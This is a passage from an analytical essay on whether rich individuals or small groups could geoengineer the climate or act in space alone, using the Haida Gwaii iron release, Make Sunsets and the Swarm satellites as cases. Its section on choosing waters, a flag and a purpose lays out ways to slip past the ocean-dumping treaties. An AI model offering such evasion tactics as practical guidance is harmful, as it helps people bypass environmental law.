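A new aircraft design has eased the bottleneck somewhat. SRM360's *Planes for SAI May Be Closer and Cheaper Than Previously Thought*, from 2026, describes the IR-1, an uncrewed plane that a small company called Iris Aero has designed but not built. The plane in the 2018 study relies on an engine developed for the B-2 stealth bomber, and Smith says the US military probably wouldn't sell that engine. The IR-1 would use a commercially available Rolls-Royce engine that already flies on some business jets.

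The company's founder, John Langford, says it could build two prototypes in three years for about $120 million. Getting the design ready for mass production would take another three years, $1 billion and a larger industrial partner. A fleet of 267 planes at $20 million each would then cost $5.34 billion and could lift a million tonnes of material a year, enough for about 0.1°C of cooling. Flying them would cost about $930 million a year, not counting airbases, the material or insurance.

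Development and the fleet would cost about $6.5 billion, before running costs. Slightly more than 26 people could pay that without spending more than a tenth of their fortunes. But the size of the fleet depends on how often each plane flies. Langford assumes two flights a day on 250 days a year. Reflective, which catalogues uncertainties about the technology, assumes eight flights a day on 350 days, which would require only about 50 planes. At the same price per plane, the initial cost falls to about $2.1 billion, which more than 110 people could pay within the same limit.

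Horton told SRM360 that the new design might cut the time needed to build a fleet from ten years to five. He added that the engine maker is still part of the US and UK defence industries, so only a few actors could start such a project. This argument is convincing for a fleet, because someone ordering hundreds of engines could not avoid attention, but less so for the two prototypes, which would need four engines in total.

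A smaller programme could also start with modified existing aircraft, which could reach the stratosphere near the poles because it begins at a lower altitude there. Particles released there would cool the planet less efficiently. Smith doubted that this option would let many actors take part. He said in Harvard Magazine's *Emergency Response to Climate Tipping Points* (2024) that only the largest economies could afford the initial cost of a fleet serving both poles.

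Horton and colleagues leave open whether their conclusions apply to a smaller start. Someone could inject enough material to affect the whole planet slightly, but little enough for a government to argue that it was causing no significant harm across borders, which is the threshold in international law. The superpowers might care less, so more countries could begin. Horton and colleagues suggest that the ability to start may matter most politically, because attitudes would probably change once a programme was under way. *The Geoengineering Put* similarly argues that a country's credible threat to act alone may push others into acting together first. A rich person might also have a large influence without paying for much cooling, by forcing governments to decide.

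A small programme would be fairly easy to stop, though. A government could ground the planes, and most of the particles would be gone within a couple of years. If the programme had cooled the planet by only 0.1°C, little warming would return. An early, small programme is therefore one of the less dangerous kinds of unilateral act. The danger grows with the amount of cooling, because the warming that returns when the programme stops becomes harmful.

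### Millions of balloons

Reynolds and Wagner themselves propose avoiding the aircraft bottleneck by replacing one Greenfinger with a crowd. They describe thousands or millions of people launching small balloons, perhaps using an online platform to coordinate where and when they release their sulphur. Some people already pay for carbon offsets, so some might pay for this, and others might join in as a form of protest. A wealthy individual or a vulnerable country could also fund the launches secretly, without needing to own any balloons.

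The scheme would need a hundred million balloons, each releasing 10 kg of sulphur dioxide, to lower the next year's temperature by about 0.1°C. Reynolds and Wagner admit that lifting enough sulphur for an appreciable effect would take more helium than the world now produces, although producers could expand supply and hydrogen is a possible substitute. Governments could restrict sales of balloons, helium and sulphur dioxide and watch for launches. Reynolds and Wagner compare this with controlling illegal drugs, which governments have agreed to prohibit but have never eradicated.

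Victor doubted that many people would launch balloons. MIT Technology Review's *Climate activists with cheap balloons could create a DIY geoengineering nightmare* quotes him agreeing that cheaper, more accessible technology "probably makes the governance problem harder". But he thought new laws would keep most people in North America and Europe from taking part, and that government-backed programmes were the more realistic risk elsewhere. He seems right about anything on the scale of millions of balloons. The comparison with drugs is weak because drug users want the product for themselves, whereas someone who launches a balloon bears the legal risk and gets almost none of the benefit.

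A technology that is cheap and easy to build could also bypass the bottleneck. *A Planetary Cooling Hose* (2025) proposes pumping material up a hose held aloft by balloons. It argues that the low cost would let more actors do this, making it more likely that one of them tries. It also suggests that one group could build the hose and others test it, so that no single group would have to take all the blame. Nobody has yet built a working version of such a hose. Horton and colleagues acknowledge in a note that their analysis may not apply if an unforeseen invention lets others deliver the material.

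### What private companies have done

Make Sunsets is the clearest example of a private actor going ahead with solar geoengineering without asking permission. Luke Iseman, a former director of hardware at the start-up funder Y Combinator, founded Make Sunsets in 2022. The company fills weather balloons with helium and sulphur dioxide and sells "cooling credits". According to Green Prophet's *Make Sunsets is launching geo-engineered cooling credits with VC money*, Make Sunsets claims that each gram of sulphur dioxide offsets the warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide for one year. Carbon dioxide can stay in the air for centuries, so a buyer who wanted to offset a tonne permanently would have to keep buying credits.

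Make Sunsets first launched balloons in Mexico in 2022, without the government's authorisation. Mexico responded with a ban, according to *Make Sunsets*, a profile on SkyLedger, a site that tracks such operators, and the company moved to Nevada. When it launched balloons in Reno in early 2023, it tracked the flight paths of two but didn't get consistent altitude readings, according to a Verge report reposted on TechYes. It therefore could not show that the sulphur had reached the stratosphere. At the time a credit cost $10 per gram, or $10,000 per kilogram, about 2,000 times Reynolds and Wagner's estimate of the cost of balloon delivery.

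In April 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) demanded information from the company under the Clean Air Act, and the company replied that it was open to regulation. SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments* reports that some experts suspected political motives behind the demand. The company had launched more than 120 balloons by April 2025, according to *Solar Geoengineering in 2025*, but their effect on the climate was certainly negligible. Even if each of 120 balloons had carried 10 kg, the total would be 1.2 tonnes, about a millionth of what it takes to cool the planet by 0.1°C for a year.

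Make Sunsets has sold credits to more than 870 people, and its investors include the venture capital firms Boost VC and Draper Associates. In December 2022 it had enough cash for 16 months, according to its newsletter (Make Sunsets, 2022). For one later month, Green Prophet reported revenue of $9,414 and spending of $40,135. On 2 December 2026 the company had 13 months of cash left, according to *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026). Sales and investment have kept it operating openly for four years, but it has grown little, and its budget is thousands of times too small to affect the climate.

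Stardust, a company developing its own reflective particles, has far more money and a very different plan. *Geoengineering the stratosphere* (Chalmin, 2026), an update for a group that campaigns against geoengineering, calls Stardust's $60 million funding round the largest yet. By September 2026 the company had raised $75 million in all and wanted governments as its customers, according to *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (Young, 2026). It has also published a paper, *From Particles to Policy* (2026), on how several states could coordinate injection.

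A company that waits for governments to buy is not a Greenfinger, because it has no customer unless a government approves. But it has a financial interest in persuading governments to approve, and its research makes deployment easier for whoever does it. Its particles may also be expensive to deploy. A study of solid particles, reported by The Debrief, found that deployment could cost about ten times as much if the particles needed ten times as many flights as modeled. All the money Stardust has raised would not cover Iris Aero's two prototypes.

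Rich people have so far had most of their influence as funders. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Who funds and who pays* (2026) cites an earlier study, which found that most financial support for solar geoengineering from 2008 to 2020 came from the technology and finance sectors and a small group of billionaire philanthropists. The foundation is critical of the field, but Reynolds and Wagner also say that philanthropists provided a substantial part of research funding, especially in the United States. Funding research gives donors some say over which questions researchers study, and it may lower the cost of acting for everyone else. It is not a unilateral act, however, because a computer model does not change the weather.

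### The dispute over acting, and the bans

Iseman argues for acting without permission because the climate is an emergency and nobody asked permission to cause it. "We shouldn't have to ask permission to try to fix it", he says in Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley's Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet's Thermostat*. More cautious supporters point to the likely benefits. *Regional Economic Impacts and Emission Responses under Solar Radiation Modification* (Bjordal, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) finds that most countries would gain economically and that low-income countries would tend to gain most. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, concluded in 2018 that stratospheric injection could keep warming below 1.5°C.

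Opponents fear that cheap cooling would weaken the will to cut emissions. Bjordal and colleagues' results give this fear some support, because emissions in their model are higher when solar geoengineering is available. Opponents also worry about changes in rainfall across borders, termination shock and how little outdoor testing there has been. Smith said in 2024 that the number of scientific field experiments on the method in the stratosphere "stands at zero". One campaign, the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, opposes even exploring such technologies as a climate policy option.

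Iseman is right that emitters never asked for consent either, but that is a better argument for stricter rules on emitters than for letting one more person act alone. If poorer countries stand to gain the most, their governments have a strong claim to take part in the decision, and a private launch gives them no say.

From 2024 to 2026, many US state legislatures considered bills to ban or strictly regulate outdoor solar geoengineering research and deployment, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026). Tennessee enacted a ban in 2024 and Florida did in 2025. Laws like these can stop a small company from launching balloons within the state, and they may also stop university experiments that would show whether the method is safe. They would do little to stop someone with a fleet of aircraft, who could fly from another state or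 country, and winds in the stratosphere would still carry the particles over Tennessee and Florida.

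## Adding iron to the ocean in a legal gap

Ocean iron fertilization adds iron to iron-poor seawater to make plankton bloom and take up carbon dioxide. It requires a boat and a few truckloads of iron powder, whereas cooling the planet with sulphur requires aircraft that nobody has built yet. The 2012 release off Haida Gwaii was larger than any experiment by scientists.

### Why a fishing boat is enough

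Phytoplankton are microscopic organisms that drift near the ocean surface and grow by photosynthesis. They need a lot of nutrients such as nitrogen, but only a tiny amount of iron. Much of the subarctic North Pacific has plenty of nitrogen but so little iron that growth stops before the nitrogen is used up, which oceanographers call iron limitation. Surface water there typically contains 0.05 to 0.1 nanomoles of iron per litre, according to *Simulated ecosystem response to volcanic iron fertilization in the subarctic Pacific ocean*, by Kearney, Tommasi and Stock. Even at the higher figure, a cubic kilometre of seawater holds less than 6 kg of iron. The top 30 metres of a patch covering 10,000 square kilometres would hold under two tonnes, so one fishing boat can carry many times the amount already there.

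Scientists had shown well before 2012 that adding iron to the ocean can make phytoplankton bloom. *A massive phytoplankton bloom induced by an ecosystem-scale iron fertilization experiment* (Coale, Johnson and colleagues, 1996) described one such bloom in the equatorial Pacific. About a dozen experiments used this approach, each with 1 to 10 tons of iron.

Storing carbon is harder than starting a bloom. As phytoplankton grow, they take carbon dioxide out of the surface water, which absorbs more from the air. The carbon stays out of the air for a long time only if dead plankton sink into the deep ocean. If animals eat the plankton near the surface, they breathe much of the carbon back out. Feeding salmon therefore conflicts with storing carbon, as Scientific American's *Pacific Ocean Hacker Speaks Out* points out.

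A bloom can also do damage, for instance by using up oxygen in deep water or changing food webs far away, and these effects might not appear for months or years. The damage probably depends on the location. Nature Asia's *気候：海洋鉄施肥によるエコロジカル・フットプリントの削減* summarises a modelling study which found that adding iron at high latitudes, instead of near the equator, could remove carbon dioxide with less ecological harm. Someone who picks a site because no law covers it may pick one where a bloom does more harm.

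### Planktos

Russ George, a Californian businessman, ran a company called Planktos that hoped to sell carbon offsets from plankton blooms. In early 2007 it announced that it would add iron to the sea off the Galápagos Islands that June. According to *Ocean Fertilization under the LC/LP*, a history by the United Nations' shipping agency, IMO, the United States, Greenpeace and the conservation body IUCN all submitted papers to the scientific advisers of the two treaties on dumping at sea. The advisers issued a public statement of concern. In November the treaties' member governments endorsed it and agreed that existing knowledge did not justify large-scale fertilization.

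That agreement was not binding, but individual governments could still obstruct the company. *World's Biggest Geoengineering Test 'Violates' UN Rules* (Lukacs, 2012) reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency warned George that the project would break US law if his ship flew a US flag, and that Spain and Ecuador barred his vessels from their ports. Planktos cancelled the project in 2008. *A Rogue Climate Experiment Outrages Scientists* (Fountain, 2012) reports that the company blamed a "disinformation campaign" for making it impossible to attract investors. Planktos went bankrupt the same year.

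### The release off Haida Gwaii

Old Massett is a Haida village of about 700 people whose economy depends mainly on salmon. Sockeye salmon returns to the Fraser, British Columbia's largest river, had exceeded 10 million in some years of the 1990s but fell to 1.4 million in 2009. In 2010 the village council set up the Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation (HSRC), according to Doyle (2013), and George became its chief scientist. George said that the council contacted him about its fish, whereas Lukacs reported that George had talked the council into the project.

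The villagers voted for the project. Guujaaw, the president of the Haida Nation, later said they were told it was a "salmon enhancement project". He said they would have refused if they had known of any possible harm or that it breached an international convention. John Disney, the council's economic development director, told critics that the council's lawyers had cleared the project.

The project cost about $2.5 million. A local credit union helped finance it, with other Haida funds as collateral. The lender had thought informed scientists generally favoured the idea. When it found that many did not, it urged HSRC to check further.

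On 22 March 2011 a senior official, Linda Porebski, told a Haida group that the government would consider the plan illegal dumping unless it had a permit, which HSRC never got. The environment ministry later said it had warned the company twice, and Disney said at least seven government agencies knew of the project. The ministry seems to have done little more than warn in the 16 months before the boat sailed, so officials in effect tolerated a project they considered prohibited.

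In July 2012 a chartered fishing boat, the *Ocean Pearl*, spread the iron in an eddy about 200 nautical miles west of the islands, in international waters. Most accounts give a total of 100 tonnes. CPR Survey's *More animal plankton after iron fertilisation?* (2014) lists 90 tons of iron sulphate in July and 30 tons of iron sulphate and iron oxide in August. The operators said the bloom covered about 10,000 square kilometres. The US ocean agency NOAA had lent the project 20 drifting buoys to measure the water, and later said HSRC had misled it by not mentioning the iron.

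The public found out only in October, when The Guardian reported the findings of the ETC Group, a Canadian organisation that campaigns against geoengineering. Two weeks later the members of the London Convention and London Protocol, the treaties on dumping at sea, issued a unanimous statement expressing "grave concern" (*International concern over ocean fertilization received unanimous backing from key meeting*, 2012).

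Canadian officers searched HSRC's offices in March 2013, and in May the company removed George from its board. HSRC asked the Supreme Court of British Columbia to set aside the search warrants or declare the alleged offences unenforceable. The judge refused, which left the company facing up to ten charges, according to The Canadian Press' *Company behind ocean fertilization experiment loses court bid to block charges*. The investigation was still open then. No charges seem to have become public since, so it appears no court has decided whether the release was illegal.

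### A village's money

George was not spending his own fortune, although news reports that called the release a rogue experiment make him sound like a Greenfinger. The money came from the community of Old Massett, and $2.5 million was a lot for it, about $3,600 per resident.

HSRC needed a vote and a loan, so the villagers and the lender each had a chance to refuse. A rich person paying cash would have needed neither, so the case is a poor guide to what such a person would do.

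The case is a much better precedent on cost. By Imberg and Shaban's figures, more than half a million people could each pay for a similar release with a tenth of their fortune. The case also shows that the person who carries out a release need not be rich. The village paid for George's plan, and a wealthy funder could have hired him just as easily.

The vote did not settle whether the project had local consent. The Haida's Hereditary Chiefs Council said that nobody could predict the consequences of tampering with nature on this scale. Gannon and Hulme's *Geoengineering at the “Edge of the World”* found opinion on the islands divided. The Haida Gwaii Observer's *Divided worldviews at play in debate over ocean fertilization* describes three main views in their results: that fertilization is "playing God", that people should test it and find out, and that the ocean is too poorly understood to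 try it yet.

### What happened to the plankton, the salmon and the carbon

The best evidence about plankton comes from samples collected by commercial ships that were already towing a collecting device in the area and happened to pass near the patch between April and October 2012. Batten and Gower (2014), in *Did the iron fertilization near Haida Gwaii in 2012 affect the pelagic...?*, compared these samples with others from the same region between 2000 and 2011. In autumn 2012, small drifting crustaceans were more abundant than average, and often more abundant than in any earlier autumn. Large phytoplankton and the tiniest animals were at their lowest on record. Batten and Gower suggest that the bloom fed the crustaceans, which then ate most of the other plankton, though they also discuss other possible causes.

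Salmon eat some of these crustaceans, but the study did not cover fish. Supporters have claimed far more than it found. An article in The Hill credits the release with Alaska's pink salmon catch the following year, which it says was four times the forecast. In 2015, Kearney and colleagues wrote that nobody had measured any direct effect on animals higher up the food chain.

Researchers had already had a similar argument about a volcano. In August 2008 Kasatochi, in the Aleutian Islands, dropped iron-rich ash over the Gulf of Alaska and set off a plankton bloom, and in 2010 unusually many sockeye salmon returned to the Fraser River. Some researchers credited the ash. Another replied that the young salmon would not have been in the iron-poor part of the gulf at the time, and that the large number of fish that spawned in 2006 was a more likely cause.

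Kearney and colleagues tested the idea with a computer model of the water, its nutrients and the food web, including 23 groups of larger animals. They raised the iron supply a thousandfold for three days and ran the model with 100 sets of parameters because many inputs were uncertain. Stocks of salmon and other large species rose by at most 10%. Other nutrients began to run short, and many species shared the extra food. The model simulated iron from a volcano, so it can't establish what happened in 2012, but the results make it hard to believe that a much smaller amount of iron quadrupled a salmon catch.

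The carbon estimates are even weaker. HSRC estimated that the bloom absorbed 5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the article in The Hill says that 15 to 20 million tons sank into the deep ocean. Victor Smetacek, a German oceanographer who ran an iron experiment in 2009 and supports the technology, told Doyle that "there was no verification."

A single uncontrolled release could not have settled any of this. HSRC had no matching eddy without added iron for comparison, and eddies in this region already carry some iron from the coast. Plankton and salmon numbers also vary greatly from year to year. Satellites could detect the bloom at the surface but not measure how much carbon sank. In a trial designed to answer these questions, scientists would add an inert tracer with the iron to follow the patch, as researchers did for 26 days in an earlier experiment in the Gulf of Alaska. They would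 also measure untreated water nearby, collect sinking material at depth and repeat the experiment. Scientists who had worked on approved experiments told Fountain that HSRC's boat and team were clearly inadequate.

The uncertainty matters because it leaves so much room for optimism. If HSRC's estimate were right, removing carbon dioxide would cost 50 cents a tonne. People emit roughly 40 billion tonnes a year, so someone who believed the estimate could think that $2 billion a year would offset a tenth of emissions. Most oceanographers would presumably dismiss the calculation, but one rich person who accepted it would be enough for a project to go ahead. The unilateralist's curse is most serious for disputed projects like this.

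### What the treaties required

The 1972 London Convention and the 1996 London Protocol, which is meant to replace it, restrict dumping at sea. The Convention has 87 member states and the Protocol has 55. Both treaties exempt material put in the sea for a purpose other than disposal, as long as this is not contrary to the treaty's aims. Nobody was trying to get rid of the iron, so the legal question was whether fertilizing the ocean is contrary to those aims.

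The members answered that question in October 2008. They defined ocean fertilization as any human activity mainly intended to stimulate the growth of phytoplankton and similar organisms. They agreed that it should be allowed only for legitimate scientific research, and that any other fertilization should count as contrary to the treaties' aims. In 2010 they adopted a framework for deciding what counts as research. A government first checks that the proposal is properly scientific, then assesses its environmental risks. It should also seek the consent of countries that the project might affect.

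In May 2008, the members of a separate treaty, the Convention on Biological Diversity, had asked governments to ensure that no ocean fertilization took place until there was an adequate scientific basis for it and a global system to control it. They exempted small scientific studies in coastal waters, provided that nobody used these to sell carbon offsets or for any other commercial purpose. Campaigners call the decision a "de facto moratorium", but it uses the verbs "requests" and "urges", which is the usual language of a non-binding decision.

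In 2013 the London Protocol's members adopted an amendment that would legally require governments that accept it to stop anyone from putting material in the sea for a listed type of marine geoengineering without a permit. Ocean fertilization is the only type listed so far, and only research can qualify for a permit. The amendment takes effect once 37 of the 55 members have accepted it. Nine had done so by November 2025 (Dixon, 2025, *London Convention and London Protocol Annual Meeting LC47/LP20 meeting 2025*). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to the 1996 Protocol* listed the same nine in August 2026, and Canada was not among them. The United Kingdom was the first to accept, in June 2016. At the average pace since then, the remaining 28 acceptances would take about 30 years.

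### Did the release break international law?

Canada's environment ministry said the iron dumping had broken international rules, naming both the London Convention and the Convention on Biological Diversity. Kristina Gjerde, an adviser to IUCN, called it "a blatant violation of two international resolutions". Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental law, disagreed in Legal Planet's *Canada’s ocean fertilization flap, and its significance*. He argued that the biodiversity decisions were purely advisory, and too badly drafted for anyone to tell what they would require if they were binding. The London Convention's members, he said, were further along but had no moratorium in effect. He thought the more interesting question was whether HSRC had broken Canadian law.

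Currie (2012), in *A Brief Primer on Ocean Fertilization*, makes a better argument for a breach than the claim that the resolutions were binding. The rules on dumping are binding, and the 2008 resolution records how the members interpret the exemption from them. If fertilization outside approved research is contrary to the treaties' aims, it is not exempt and counts as dumping.

Parson seems right that the resolutions created no new duties, but he does not address this argument about existing ones. Even if Currie is correct, the duty to prevent dumping belonged to Canada, which had refused approval and was investigating. (In space, by contrast, a treaty makes governments responsible for private activities.) HSRC could be punished only under Canadian law. It argued that Canada's pollution laws did not apply and that the international resolutions had no legal force. The court refused to quash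 the warrants without deciding either point.

### Choosing waters, a flag and a purpose

A more careful operator could exploit this gap better than HSRC did. The simplest step is to go more than 200 nautical miles from land, beyond the zone in which a coastal state controls the sea's resources. The London treaties would still cover a ship that flies a member's flag or loads its cargo in a member's territory, so the operator would also need a flag and a port from states outside the treaties. Dozens of states belong to neither treaty. Buying the iron would not attract attention. HSRC's supplier mainly sold feed supplements for farm animals and told Doyle that it did not track how such buyers used its products.

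The stated purpose matters too. The 2008 definition covers releases meant to help salmon as well as those meant to store carbon, because both work by stimulating plankton. But it excludes conventional aquaculture, so an operator might claim to be farming fish. George called his project a "state-of-the-art study" and denied that it was geoengineering.

Local consent doesn't exempt a project from the law, but it can make a government reluctant to enforce it. HSRC's lawyer said officers in bullet-proof vests had found "a bunch of nice kids" studying plankton. A government would find it easier to prosecute a foreign billionaire than an Indigenous village trying to save its fishery, so a rich person might well look for a village like that to work with.

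HSRC used only some of these options. Its offices and its lender were in Canada, so Canadian officers could search its records. Someone with no assets or staff in the country would have had much less to fear from those officers.

### Why nobody seems to have repeated it

HSRC later reappeared as a company called Oceaneos with plans for Chile, according to teaching material from SESYNC, an American research centre. No release seems to have followed, and no one else appears to have released iron on a similar scale since 2012.

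The lack of a buyer probably explains this better than the law does. Planktos failed when investors stayed away, and governments had agreed on nothing binding at the time. HSRC had hoped to sell carbon credits, but the United Nations had postponed the scheme HSRC was counting on, partly because it is hard to verify how long carbon stays in the sea. Damage to reputation mattered mostly because it frightened off investors and worried the credit union. The law still had some effect. Port bans and searches are expensive for a small company, and it would be hard to sell credits from an activity that governments have said should not be allowed.

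None of this would do much to stop a rich person who didn't need the money back. Such a person needs no investors or lenders and may not care what oceanographers think. On the other hand, more than half a million people can apparently afford a release, and in 14 years none of them is known to have paid for one. Very few can have wanted to, or they were put off by something other than cost. (A secret release is possible, since the one in 2012 went unreported for three months, but satellites would probably show a large bloom.)

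### Ocean carbon projects in 2025 and 2026

A market for ocean carbon removal is developing, which could weaken the restraint that has mattered most. According to Dixon, many countries at the London treaties' 2025 meeting worried about the large number of private projects that hope to sell carbon credits and do not necessarily have permits or share their data. These projects use several methods, and most of them fall outside the 2013 amendment, which covers only fertilization.

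Licensed trials are also possible. ECOticias's *Researchers released 16,500 gallons of sodium hydroxide into the ocean* (2026) describes a trial near Cape Cod, the first of its kind with a permit from the US Environmental Protection Agency. Scientists added sodium hydroxide, an alkaline chemical that makes seawater less acidic, and tracked the patch with dye for five days. Nobody seems to have run a permitted iron trial in 2025 or 2026, but some scientists would like to. In September 2026 an international coalition agreed on principles for iron research at sea, including transparency and common standards, according to Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *New international coalition establishes shared principles for responsible research* (2026).

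There is less agreement about what governments should do. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Marine Carbon Dioxide Removal Policy* (2026) proposes a new authority under the United Nations' law of the sea. HOME Alliance (2026), a coalition that opposes geoengineering, wants governments to exclude marine carbon credits from the international carbon market. According to the IMO's *Statement on Marine Geoengineering*, the London treaties' members are working on another resolution and on definitions for four more techniques. They are also considering an interpretation of the 2013 amendment that would bar anyone from profiting directly from an experiment. That would remove the motive for a company like Planktos, but not for a donor who expects no return.

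## Private spaceflight and the licence to launch

Spaceflight is a good test of how far licensing can restrain a rich person, because the law is much stronger in space than at sea. One reason is that a rocket has to leave from one of a few launch sites and is visible from many kilometres away, while anyone can load iron powder onto a fishing boat at an ordinary dock. Another is that governments accepted responsibility for private activity in space in 1967, before any private company had a rocket that could reach orbit.

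### What it costs to reach orbit

In *The Recent Large Reduction in Space Launch Cost* (2018), NASA engineer Harry Jones compared launch costs to low Earth orbit. The Space Shuttle, which NASA flew from 1981 to 2011, could carry 27,500 kg at about $1.5 billion per flight, or about $54,500 per kilogram. SpaceX advertised its Falcon 9 at $62 million for up to 22,800 kg, or about $2,700 per kilogram.

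This twentyfold fall is somewhat exaggerated. The Shuttle figure is what NASA spent, while the Falcon 9 figure is what SpaceX charged. The Falcon 9 figure also combines the 22,800 kg the rocket can lift when SpaceX discards the first stage with an advertised price that assumed SpaceX would recover it. By 2024 the price had risen to about $70 million, and a Falcon 9 that recovers its first stage lifts about 17,500 kg. At that price, a full load costs the customer about $4,000 per kilogram, roughly a fourteenth of the Shuttle's cost.

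SpaceX pays much less for a launch than its customers do. In 2020 one of its managers put the cost of launching a reused Falcon 9 at about $28 million, or $1,600 per kilogram with a full load. Elon Musk put the cost of one additional flight at about $15 million. SpaceX has kept most of these savings, so cheaper rockets have helped their owner more than its customers.

Starship, SpaceX's much larger rocket, is meant to be fully reusable and to lift more than 100 tonnes. In February 2022 Musk predicted that within two or three years a flight would cost less than $10 million, or under $100 per kilogram. By October 2025 Starship had made 11 test flights and had not yet carried a paying customer's satellite. Even if SpaceX's costs eventually fall that far, the price to customers could stay far higher unless another company offers something similar.

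Under the one-tenth rule, every billionaire on Forbes's list could afford a $70 million Falcon 9 launch. At the Shuttle's cost per kilogram, the same load would have cost about $950 million, which fewer than 400 people could pay today. Small satellites are far cheaper to launch because they can share a rocket. In 2024 SpaceX charged $300,000 to carry 50 kg, which many multimillionaires could pay. Money is a weak limit on N in spaceflight, so most of the restraint has to come from bottlenecks and the law.

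### Who answers for a private rocket

Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes each member state internationally responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies. It also requires the "appropriate" state to authorise private activities and supervise them continuously. A government therefore can't avoid responsibility by saying that a company acted alone, as it might if a ship released iron on the high seas.

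The state may also have to pay for damage caused by a private launch. Under the treaty and the 1972 Liability Convention, a launching state is one that launches an object, arranges for someone else to launch it, or provides the territory or facility for the launch. If the object does damage on the ground or hits an aircraft in flight, the launching state owes compensation even if nobody was careless. For damage in space, it pays only if it or people it is responsible for were at fault. When a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million.

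Several countries can be launching states for the same object, and each can be liable for all the damage. This makes it harder to escape responsibility by picking a permissive country, because the country with the launch site has its own reason to check what it is launching. The United States passes part of the risk to launch companies by requiring them to buy insurance, although the government may cover claims above the insured amount.

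But the convention defines damage as death, injury, other harm to health, or loss of or damage to property. A satellite that spoiled the night sky for everyone might cause no damage of these kinds that a government could claim for.

### One satellite and three agencies

Reflect Orbital, a Californian start-up, wants to sell sunlight after dark. Its first test satellite, Eärendil-1, would carry a mirror 18 metres wide and light up a patch of ground at least 5 km across. *Sunlight on Demand?* (2026) estimates that the light would be about as bright as a full moon, while Scientific American's *U.S. approval of giant ‘space mirror’ satellite alarms astronomers* puts it at four times that. The company hopes to have more than 50,000 mirrors in orbit by 2035.

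Eärendil-1 needed a licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio transmissions to and from satellites and reviews plans for avoiding space debris. Zhang (2026), in *FCC Approves Reflecting Satellite Opposed by Astronomers*, reports that the FCC received about 1,800 comments on the application and that the American Astronomical Society formally petitioned it to refuse. On 9 July 2026 the FCC approved a test of up to two years. Astronomy's *FCC approves Reflect Orbital filing for mirror in space* (2026) reports that the agency found that the radio signals would not interfere with other users and that the debris plans were adequate, but that it had no authority over light pollution or damage to telescopes. It carried out no environmental review, because a 1986 rule exempts satellites.

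The FCC judged that harm from the mirror was unlikely and that the benefits of testing outweighed it. The licence includes a commitment to work with NASA and the National Science Foundation to protect astronomy, but astronomers had wanted a formal agreement, which the FCC has previously required of SpaceX and others.

A satellite that takes images of the Earth needs a separate licence from the US Commerce Department's Office of Space Commerce, but an orbiting mirror presumably doesn't.

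The third agency is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses launches from American soil and reviews what the rocket will carry. The Space Review's *The curious case of the transgressing tardigrades (part 2)* explains how the payload review works. The payload's owner writes to the FAA describing the payload, its final orbit, what it will do and any hazardous materials on board. The FAA then consults other departments, including Defense and State, about whether launching it would endanger public safety, property, national security, foreign policy or the country's international obligations. Officials approve the payload unless something, such as missing information, concerns them. Their approval becomes part of the rocket operator's application for a launch licence, and the owner must report any later changes.

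In theory, officials could use this review to object to a mirror that might dazzle pilots, but the FAA's authority is mainly over the launch. Ground Based Space Matters' *No Tardigrades Here*, an article by a space lawyer, points out that the FAA can ask about the flight only up to the point where the rocket operator stops controlling the payload.

After that point, no agency clearly licenses what many new kinds of spacecraft do. The Office of Space Commerce's *Department of Commerce Proposal Responding to Executive Order 14335 Section 5* (2026) lists activities such as satellite repair, data centres in orbit, and operations and mining on the Moon. Article VI still requires the United States to authorise and supervise all of these. Taylor Jordan, the head of the office, told Congress that the FCC "did not answer the question about in-space activities" in the case of Eärendil-1.

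Jordan's office has proposed a new certificate for such missions, which it would normally grant within 120 days if no department objected. Jordan said the office would consider effects on astronomy. Applying would be voluntary, because binding rules would need an act of Congress, according to Breaking Defense's *Industry bullish on DoC draft license process for novel space activities* (2026). Companies had until 5 October 2026 to volunteer for a pilot phase. The Office of Space Commerce's *Call For Interest* (2026) says that a certificate will have "no direct legal effect" on its own. Companies that expect no objections are presumably the most likely to apply. For now, a satellite can hold every licence it needs even though its main activity is unregulated.

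### Swarm's four satellites

In December 2017 the FCC refused to let Swarm Technologies, a start-up, launch and operate four satellites. Each was a quarter of the size of a standard small satellite, and officials worried that tracking stations couldn't reliably follow objects that small, which would increase the risk of a collision. In January 2018 an Indian rocket put all four into orbit anyway, along with 27 other satellites. According to Fortune (2018), this was the first time a company had launched satellites without authorisation from any government regulator.

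The FCC found out in March, according to the trade magazine In Compliance. Swarm admitted what it had done only after the FCC had discovered it, according to the FCC's order, *In the Matter of Swarm Technologies, Inc* (2018). Investigators also found unauthorised radio tests, some using weather balloons. The FCC revoked permission for Swarm's next launches, and in December Swarm agreed to pay $900,000, follow a five-year compliance plan and, for three years, report to the FCC before launches.

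A billionaire would hardly notice a $900,000 penalty. Losing permission for later launches was probably worse for Swarm, because it wanted a network of 100 satellites and needed the FCC's approval to run it. A hearing on whether Swarm was fit to hold any licence could have ended its business, but the FCC decided not to hold one. SpaceX bought the company in 2021. The threat of losing future licences deters a company that has to keep coming back to the regulator, but it would not deter someone who wanted to put one object in orbit and never needed another licence.

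The launch was public, but the FCC's refusal did not reach the people loading the rocket in another country. They could have stopped the satellites by asking to see a licence.

### The tardigrades on Beresheet

Beresheet was a lunar lander built by SpaceIL, an Israeli non-profit. SpaceX launched it from Florida in February 2019, so it went through the FAA's payload review. It crashed on the Moon on 11 April. It carried a digital library of 30 million pages for the Arch Mission Foundation, an American non-profit. In August the foundation's head, the entrepreneur Nova Spivack, told *Wired* that the library also contained samples of human DNA and thousands of tardigrades, animals less than a millimetre long that can survive extreme conditions while dormant (CTech's *Beresheet May Have Unleashed a Horde of Water Bears on the Moon*, 2019).

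Spivack and an engineer had added the animals a few weeks before delivering the library. "We didn't tell them we were putting life in this thing", Spivack said, explaining that space agencies dislike last-minute changes (TechSpot, *Failed Israeli lunar lander Beresheet had a secret biological payload*). SpaceIL had told the FAA about the lander's hazardous materials and scientific work, but apparently nobody told the FAA about the animals (SpaceWatch.Global).

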